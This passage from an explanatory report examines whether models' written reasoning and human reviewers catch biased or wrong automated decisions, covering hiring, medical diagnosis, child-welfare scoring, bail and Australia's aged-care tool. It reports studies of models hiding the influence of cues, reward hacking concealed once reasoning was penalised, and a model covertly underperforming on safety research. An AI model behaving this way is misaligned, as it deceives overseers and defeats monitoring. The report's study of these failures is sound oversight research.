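$V$ alone can mislead a buyer, as an invented comparison shows. Model A follows cues half the time and records doing so in 60 per cent of those cases, so $U$ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Model B follows cues 10 per cent of the time and records doing so in 20 per cent of those cases, so $U$ is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Model A looks more candid because its $V$ is higher, but it produces more than twice as many silently influenced answers.

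Zaman and Srivastava object to the mention test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) because a cue can shape the written steps without appearing in them, and those steps can still be how the model reached its answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. The objection seems right, but it offers limited reassurance in a hiring case. A model might reject an applicant because of what it wrote about her employment gap, when it would have written only half a sentence about the same gap on a CV with a different name. She would still have grounds for complaint, and the explanation would give her no hint of them.

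Some influences take effect before the written reasoning starts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models relied more on a source when its methodology sounded professional, whether the thinking text was switched on or off. On the paper's measure of reliance, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones. The written reasoning neither caused this weakness nor corrected it. An insurer's model that reads medical reports might likewise rely on a well-written report full of impossible numbers.

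In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026) describes two cases it uncovered. An early version of Claude sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. The tool showed that the model had inferred from slight clues, such as the word "vodka", that the user's real language was Russian, but had not told the user. The researchers traced the fault to badly assembled training data. They also rigged a calculator to return a wrong result. The model had already computed the right answer internally, and it gave that answer without mentioning the mismatch. The user got a correct number, but anyone auditing the record would have credited it to the calculator.

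### Google's training accident

If a model's stated reasons sometimes refer to things they shouldn't, an obvious remedy is to penalize the model for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did something like this by accident. A penalty meant for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

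Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone tracking only the words would have wrongly reported a large improvement.

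That 26 per cent is only a proxy for the rise in the number of hacks. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 were silent. If the number of hacks did rise by 26 per cent, there would be 1,260 by the end, and about 459 of them would be silent, roughly four times as many as at the start.

This was one small run and was not part of any production model. However, Google compared it with a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking there stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause. OpenAI had also reported in 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and hid the intent behind it.

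An employer or its software vendor might tune a screening model by deducting points whenever an explanation mentions the applicant's age. The model can then improve its score equally well by no longer using age or by no longer mentioning it, so the penalty does not favour the first. A milder version of this problem can occur without training, when a team tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the fewest explanations mentioning age. Those instructions may reduce age bias, or they may only keep age out of the explanations.

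Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary on the safety report, approvingly quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against its monitors. Such policies are easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per cent of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. An employer that buys a model from one of these companies has no practical way to tell how much training pressure the model's reasoning has been under.

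Rewarding disclosure seems to work better than punishing it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge cues that influenced it, and the share of influenced answers that mentioned the cue rose from 8 to 42 per cent. The share rose further, to 94 per cent, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers matching a cue. Undetected hacks made up 6 per cent of that model's responses, against 88 per cent for a model that had not been trained to acknowledge cues. Nguyen and Cox got a similar but smaller effect in three small models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran. Neither method is meant to stop a model from following the cue. In Nguyen and Cox's experiments, the models used cues about as often as before, but less often without mentioning them.

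### Hiring and diagnosis

The evidence from hiring is, if anything, worse than the evidence from exam questions with planted hints. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen CVs that differed in signals of race and sex. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple set-ups but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, even when the only clue to an applicant's race was their college.

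*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example in which the model's reasoning did reveal what influenced it. The model had to assign a diagnosis code to a patient's case. The prompt included a user's guess, R18.8 (fluid in the abdomen), and an instruction to conceal the guess. Without the guess, the model never produced R18.8 in 20 runs. With it, the model kept weighing R18.8 against another code and returning to R18.8 because the user had suggested it. In one run, 25 sentences referred to the user. A doctor reading this reasoning would easily see that the model was deferring to somebody. However, it is a small research model, and these were the most verbose runs the researchers sampled. Other runs on the same question referred to the guess much less.

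R18.8 was the correct code, so an accuracy check would have counted the answer as a success, like the bank's lucky refusal in the loan example. But the model never reached that code without the guess. The problem shows up only when answers with and without the guess are compared, or in the reasoning from a verbose run.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes a similar comparison that OpenAI ran on its own staff's work. Researchers had noticed the model doing oddly poor work on safety research, so they built coding tasks that matched except for the stated purpose. The model completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was labelled safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was labelled capabilities work. In most of the sessions that had raised the suspicion, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision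 to do less, and the automated monitors had not flagged misalignment.

### A paired test, worked through

Suppose an employer wants to know whether applicants' names affect its screening model. It takes 1,000 old applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one is from Claire Bennett and the other from Nasreen Akhtar. It runs all 2,000 copies separately and records the results:

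| | Akhtar invited | Akhtar rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Bennett invited** | 300 | 60 |
| **Bennett rejected** | 25 | 615 |

The 915 pairs with the same result for both names carry no information about which name does better. The other 85 flipped, 60 in Bennett's favour and 25 in Akhtar's. If the name made no difference, each flip would be a coin toss, and the employer should expect about 42.5 each way with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{85}/2$, or 4.6. Sixty is 3.8 standard deviations above that. The usual way to write this is McNemar's test, which divides the squared difference between the two kinds of flip by their total:

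$$\frac{(60-25)^2}{60+25} = \frac{35^2}{85} \approx 14.4$$

A value above 3.84 would come up by chance in 5 per cent of tests, and a value of 14.4 or more in about one in 7,000.

Bennett gets an invitation 36 per cent of the time and Akhtar 32.5 per cent, a gap of 3.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.3. Not all of the 85 flips come from the name, because many models give slightly different answers when run twice on the same text. The employer can measure this noise by running the Bennett copies a second time. If about 50 of them flip, then about 50 of the 85 flips are noise and the name accounts for the other 35. The noise goes equally in both directions, so it doesn't bias the test.

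Now suppose that none of the 2,000 explanations mentions a name. Bennett's might refer to "strong client-facing experience" and Akhtar's, on the same CV, to "limited evidence of leadership". Both are fair comments on the CV, and a recruiter in normal use sees only one of them, so has no reason to object. The paired test establishes that the name changed the outcome, because only the name differed. Reading all 2,000 explanations, however carefully, would not establish this, because the evidence is the difference between two outcomes, and each explanation covers only one.

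It also avoids two difficulties that hospitals had in monitoring the sepsis model. The employer doesn't have to wait for outcomes, because it doesn't need to know who would have been a good hire. And the employer can make as many pairs as it likes for a group that is rare among real applicants.

The test only covers the inputs that somebody thought to change, and CVs contain many other signals, such as a college or a women's rugby club. If the test uses only one pair of names, the effect might come from those names and not from the groups they suggest, so a better design would use dozens of pairs. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the model favours women for nursing jobs and men for warehouse jobs, the flips could split 40 to 40 and the statistic would be zero, so the employer should decide before the test which types of job to analyse separately. The test measures average bias and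 cannot identify which of last year's rejected applicants lost out because of that bias. Those applicants can't run the test themselves because they have no access to the system.

### What reading the reasons still catches

How much a reviewer learns from finding nothing wrong in an explanation depends on how often the model's reasoning discloses the flaw. If an improper factor affects 100 of 1,000 rejections and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with hints, reviewers find 25. The other 75 remain among 975 clean-looking explanations, so the chance that a clean explanation hides the flaw falls from 10 per cent to 7.7. At the disclosure rate of the 2026 open-weight models' thinking text, the chance would be about 1.3 per cent. If the reasoning never mentions the factor, as with race and sex in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the chance stays at 10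 per cent however carefully anyone reads.

An explanation with a visible error is much stronger evidence. If a model that handles housing claims writes "£150 a week × 4 = £600 a month", the rule is wrong and every similar claim needs checking. A false statement of fact, such as the claim that the kitchen manager never managed staff, is reason enough to look at the case again, whether or not it was the true cause of the decision. A paired test on names would miss all of these errors, which are in the data and the rules.

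Reading a model's reasoning also takes little human effort, because a second model can do most of it. OpenAI found in 2025 that models often state their intentions openly, even writing "Let's hack", and that another language model can flag such passages. Google calls this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from many of the leading laboratories, describes readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity". That opportunity may already be shrinking. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has written that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". GPT-6 Astra can do considerably more than its predecessor without writing down any reasoning.

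Reading a model's written reasoning does not always help a reviewer spot violations. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions, and 51 per cent when the records also included the full written reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation neither gives the number of records nor explains the difference, and that in other tests the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. One possible explanation is that a plausible account of an action makes the reviewer less inclined to question it.

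## Experiments on human reviewers: how often people catch a system's mistakes

A recruiter who distrusts a model's written reasons can still read the application and decide herself. Many rules depend on this kind of human check. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also requires suppliers to make overseers aware of automation bias. In the United States, clinicians must sign off refusals of treatment in Medicare's WISeR programme.

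To measure how well human reviewers catch errors, researchers need outputs they know are wrong. They usually plant the errors themselves, much as other researchers plant cues to test a model's explanations.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

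Three graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which doctors had seen errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent for doctors given sound advice and 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 8 to 20). Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

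The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on those. However, no group in the trial worked without AI, and the control group had correct advice on every case. That advice presumably raised its scores, so some gap would have appeared even if every doctor had spotted and ignored every planted error. The harm from bad advice compared with no advice is therefore probably smaller than 14 points.

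*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 45.5 per cent. Hospitals would probably tolerate far fewer errors than 12 in 40, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist than of how often this happens in a clinic.

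A study of skin disease also recorded doctors' answers before they saw the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer of a language model called CORA and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether those sources supported the answer and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

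In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, so they were not deferring blindly, but whether they kept it depended heavily on the citations. When the doctor thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. These are small numbers, and a doctor who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, Jabbour and colleagues found something similar with visual explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate in their experiment, and the explanations did not eliminate the effect.

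### Screening applicants with a biased assistant

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose three out of five applicants to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Four applicants were equally qualified. Two of them were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. The fifth was a decoy without the right qualifications. Each participant completed up to four rounds of four minutes each, for 1,526 rounds in all.

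The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias. Participants first made one choice with no recommendation and one with a neutral recommendation. They then saw moderately biased recommendations, at rates the team had measured in real language models, and severely biased ones, where the system recommended only one racial group. For well-paid jobs, for example, the moderate setting could favour white over Black candidates about 84 per cent of the time. Half of the biases went against common stereotypes.

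Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose white and other candidates at equal rates. With biased AI, their choices shifted towards whichever group it favoured, and they followed severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference. When people first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, they selected candidates who went against the stereotype 13 per cent more often. The lead researcher said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless these were obvious.

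Because the four real candidates were equally good, participants who accepted two recommended white men had chosen two good candidates and hadn't exactly missed a mistake. The flaw was in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw only two choices with a biased recommendation. A recruiter who reviews one file at a time is in much the same position, and a paired test like those described for language models would help her more than reading the files more closely.

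The participants were also online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased system. The professionals did not tell the two systems apart, and followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whichever system it came from. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system did reduce gender bias.

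### Bad scores at a child welfare hotline

Staff sometimes notice a system's mistakes. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a machine-learning system that scores calls to its child welfare hotline from 1 to 20, using the family's history in public records. A call worker listens to the allegation, looks at the score and decides whether to send someone to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the system labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

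For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros in place of the recorded values, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

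Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. What social workers found on their visits mostly supported these decisions. They opened a case or offered services to more than half of the families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they visited.

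Workers caught many cases that the system had scored too low, but they were worse at overriding scores that were too high. More than half of the calls with a mistaken mandatory label still led to an investigation, and below the top band, workers treated overscored calls much like correctly scored ones. An unnecessary investigation is serious for a family. However, a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, and that corrected score may itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. Many of the errors were also small.

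De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had information from the call itself and could look up the correct records, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. The researchers could not test either explanation, and they say people hired later might do worse.

Newer field evidence from medicine is weaker. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the assessments. But the comparison does not measure whether the doctors would have caught an error.

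### Judges who overrule the algorithm

A reviewer can also replace a good output with a bad one. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a US city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

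The researchers could not see whether detained defendants would have failed to appear in court, so they developed a method to estimate the accuracy of the judges' overrides without that information. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events. The later journal version by Angelova and colleagues has the same figures.

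Greater accountability may not improve human review. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing re-election. Shortly before the vote, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and afterwards they went back to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Evidence from Kentucky suggests why judges might follow a recommendation they doubt. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that decisions changed even where the risk predictions had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the risk a judge takes, because a judge who followed it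 is partly protected from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Training people to recognise automation bias would do little to change that incentive.

The hotline workers and the judges had different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. A worker who sees three earlier referrals in the file can tell that a score computed from zero referrals is wrong. Overruling a sound statistical prediction is harder, because the judge has to predict a stranger's behaviour better than a model fitted to thousands of cases. This suggests that human reviewers are better at catching wrong inputs than doubtful inferences.

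### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 20 errors and leaves 30, but she also introduces about 28 new ones (3 per cent of 950). About 58 decisions are now wrong, so the review has increased the number of errors even though she left 97 per cent of the correct decisions unchanged.

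Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the share of errors the reviewer catches and $w$ the share of correct decisions she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

and review reduces errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w$$

If a system gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. If she catches 40 per cent of the errors, she can wrongly change at most 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions. If she wrongly changes 3 per cent, she has to catch more than 57 per cent of the errors.

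| Wrong before review, per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 3% | 58.5 |
| 50 | 40% | 1% | 39.5 |
| 50 | 60% | 3% | 48.5 |
| 100 | 40% | 3% | 87 |
| 20 | 40% | 3% | 41.4 |

The same reviewer is useful when the system gets 100 decisions wrong but harmful when it gets 20 wrong. For a reviewer with her skills, the break-even error rate is 7 per cent. An operator who improves a system without changing the review step may therefore make that step harmful.

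For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is that more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example, 20 of 48.5 are right, or 41 per cent. An operator can estimate this share without knowing the system's error rate by having a second person re-examine a sample of overrides.

Some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 50 of the system's errors are wrongful refusals of a benefit, and the reviewer's own mistakes are all payments to people who don't qualify. She is then worth having if a wrongful refusal is at least about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and many people would say it is. The operator could also send her only the cases where errors are likely. If 200 borderline cases contain 35 of the 50 errors, reviewing only those would fix 14 errors and introduce about 5, leaving about 41 errors in total with a fifth of the work.

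In the dermatology study, the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), while doctors using it were right in 82.6 per cent. Seen as reviewers of CORA, the doctors fixed 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, which raised the number of errors to 128. Exam questions favour the system, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and learn things that the question leaves out. But *AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

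### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that as a result the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a tool's error rate can reply that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision.

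The second flaw depends on the first, since an agency could justifiably rely on reviewers who reliably caught the errors. The hotline workers show that people can catch errors reliably, but they had unusually good conditions. Hindi (2025) reports Green's later comment that overseers often have many cases and little time.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than making the individual reviewer the main safeguard. Before a system goes live, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Reviewers or appeals would still have to catch individual errors.

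### Reviews that exist only on paper

In all the experiments, someone looked at each case, but in British recruitment that may often not happen. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, it concluded that many of those using automated recruitment are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions. Most thought they were not, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through.

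UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. According to the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring beforehand does not count. In the ICO's example, a manager's software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green ones and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same round may have had a proper review.

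The reason is mostly the number of cases. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. At five minutes each, one person would need about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read them all, and the company bought the software to save that time.

Employers who believed these decisions had meaningful human review had not put in place the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions, and many did not properly tell candidates that automation was deciding. The supposed review left candidates with less protection, which is a fairly concrete example of what Green warns about.

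The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered, it was not an audit, and the ICO did not look at whether anyone had lost a job unfairly. The ICO also gives no figure for "many". It cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. In a 2024 American survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, 21 per cent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. If employers misjudge their own processes the way the ICO found, both figures are probably too low.

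### Designing a better review

Unlike Green, De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should strengthen people's ability to spot and correct mistakes. Limited evidence supports several ways of doing this.

Giving reviewers more time might reduce over-reliance, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase it. But everyone had the same amount of time in Qazi's first trial and in the Washington experiment, so employers can't use either to determine how many minutes per file would be enough.

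Warnings have helped more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training used ChatGPT-5.1, and its suggestions again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light that combined accuracy ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Errors that researchers write into a suggestion may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes itself, which the others might share.

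Another idea is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion after the doctor's own, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. The dermatologists also answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to back a wrong one. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent deference, but it lets an operator compare the two answers and see who changed their mind and whether they should have.

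An operator could also slip test cases with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work, and remove them before they affect anyone. The trials with planted errors show that this works for measuring reviewers, but none tested whether regular test cases keep staff alert. An experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives some reason to doubt that they would. Participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article argues that the law should require tests of oversight.

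The tests would also need to include cases the system got right. With 100 files it got wrong, an operator could measure a 40 per cent catch rate to within about 10 points. The operator would need about 1,400 files it got right to tell whether a reviewer wrongly changes 3 per cent of correct decisions or only the tolerable 2.1 per cent. That is a lot of unproductive reading for one employee but manageable across a department.

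The effect of independent evidence is harder to test in an experiment, since researchers usually write the whole case file. The best support for its value comes from the hotline, where workers had the phone call and the original records, and from the minority of judges who seem to have used facts the algorithm lacked. CORA's citations were a poor substitute because the system that gave the wrong answer also chose the sources. The hotline workers could also act on what they knew, though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. Under a rule like the one in Australian aged care, which forbids assessors to override the tool, they would have had to use a score even when they could see it was wrong.

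## Australia's aged care assessment tool: a decision that assessors cannot override

Australia's Support at Home programme subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening to help older people stay in their own homes. Since 1 November 2025, a rule-based system called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set each applicant's level of funding and priority. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, but by law cannot change the result. When the IAT went live, assessors who thought a funding level was clinically wrong could not ask a supervisor to approve an exception, as hotline workers in Allegheny County could when they disagreed with a mandatory label.

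### From interview to funding level

The assessor works for an organisation contracted by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, and visits or phones the applicant. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that about 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone and that a complex case can take up to three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

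The interview follows a digital form that covers physical, cognitive and social needs. The form includes 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires, some of which the assessor uses only if earlier answers call for them. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes the three layers the algorithm then works through: what the applicant can and cannot do, how well current arrangements meet those needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with the same results on the first two layers.

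Suppose two men both need help to shower. The first layer would rate their needs equally. If one lives with a daughter who helps him every morning, the second layer would probably rate his needs lower. If the other man is also losing his memory, the third layer might rate his needs higher still.

Applicants who qualify for Support at Home get one of eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026.

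The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields, but these don't affect the level or the priority. For example, if a woman's husband does all her lifting and is about to have a hip replacement, the assessor can write that down and take it into account in her support plan, which sets out how she might spend her funding. But it will not affect how much funding she gets unless a question on the form captures it.

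Finally, an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the result. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate's decision is to run the algorithm and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. So the delegate can catch a wrong answer on the form but cannot fix a wrong rule, inference or goal.

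The Australian National Audit Office, in *Aged care single assessment system*, calls the IAT a rules-based algorithm, and the same answers always produce the same level. In an October 2025 email, the department described the third layer as regression equations. The weights in such equations are normally fitted to past cases, so part of the formula was probably learned from data before officials fixed it in place.

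### How the override disappeared

Development of the IAT began in 2020. In 2022 assessors tried it on actors playing older people, in a trial that Flinders University oversaw. They could override the result in that trial. From April 2023 assessors used the form in a three-month national trial, which produced 22,002 assessments.

The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the national trial's data for the department. It considered whether the data was good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside funding decisions without determining them. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period with no effect on anyone's funding, much as hospitals run a sepsis model silently before acting on its alerts. It also said its review did not cover whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

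The officials at the Senate hearing said the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before launch, to remove the override. Assessors had expected one. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised it.

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department sent out a revised manual. It allowed assessors to use an override only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points for that day, the department explained that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different level to be approved. In a prepared answer, it also said that assessors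 could not override the result for First Nations people, although they could choose culturally appropriate tests within the form.

### The department's case for a fixed result

Greg Pugh, the senior official at the hearing, said that under the old system people with similar clinical needs had received vastly different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, the highest level, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds. Because the aged care budget is limited, money allocated to people who don't need it is unavailable to people in the queue.

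The 60 per cent figure is better evidence than the A$4 billion in unspent money. Some of the difference may reflect older or sicker populations, but only a very large difference in health could explain all of it. Unspent money can have other causes. When an MP raised a A$1.4 billion underspend in the last financial year, after the algorithm had taken over, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity to deliver services. The same shortage could explain part of the A$4 billion.

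A fixed formula removes one source of unequal treatment, but its benefit depends on whether the formula is right. Suppose 100 people all need level 5. Assessors using their own judgement might put 60 of them at level 5 and the rest a level too high or too low. A formula that measures their needs correctly would put all 100 at level 5. But if they share a condition that the form hardly covers, the formula might consistently put all 100 at level 4, leaving every one of them with less support than they need. Regional statistics like Pugh's show differences between assessors, but not an error that affects everyone in a group equally.

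The formula also cannot make assessors' answers consistent. One assessor might record that a woman "manages with difficulty" on the stairs and another that she needs help, especially if the first only phoned and the second visited. Pugh said that the IAT is only as strong as the information entered into it. Assessors probably still exercise some of their old discretion, but they now do so when filling in the form instead of when making the final decision, which makes it harder to see.

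The department also defends the rules by citing the 22,000 assessments in the 2023 trial and the more than 200,000 completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. Data on this scale is useful for working out what the applicant population looks like. But according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party, officials confirmed at a parliamentary hearing that the algorithm now in use had no live trial before launch. Both claims can be true, because the department tried out the questions and used the answers to build a formula, but did not then test the finished formula on real applicants.

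### Objections from assessors, families and a designer

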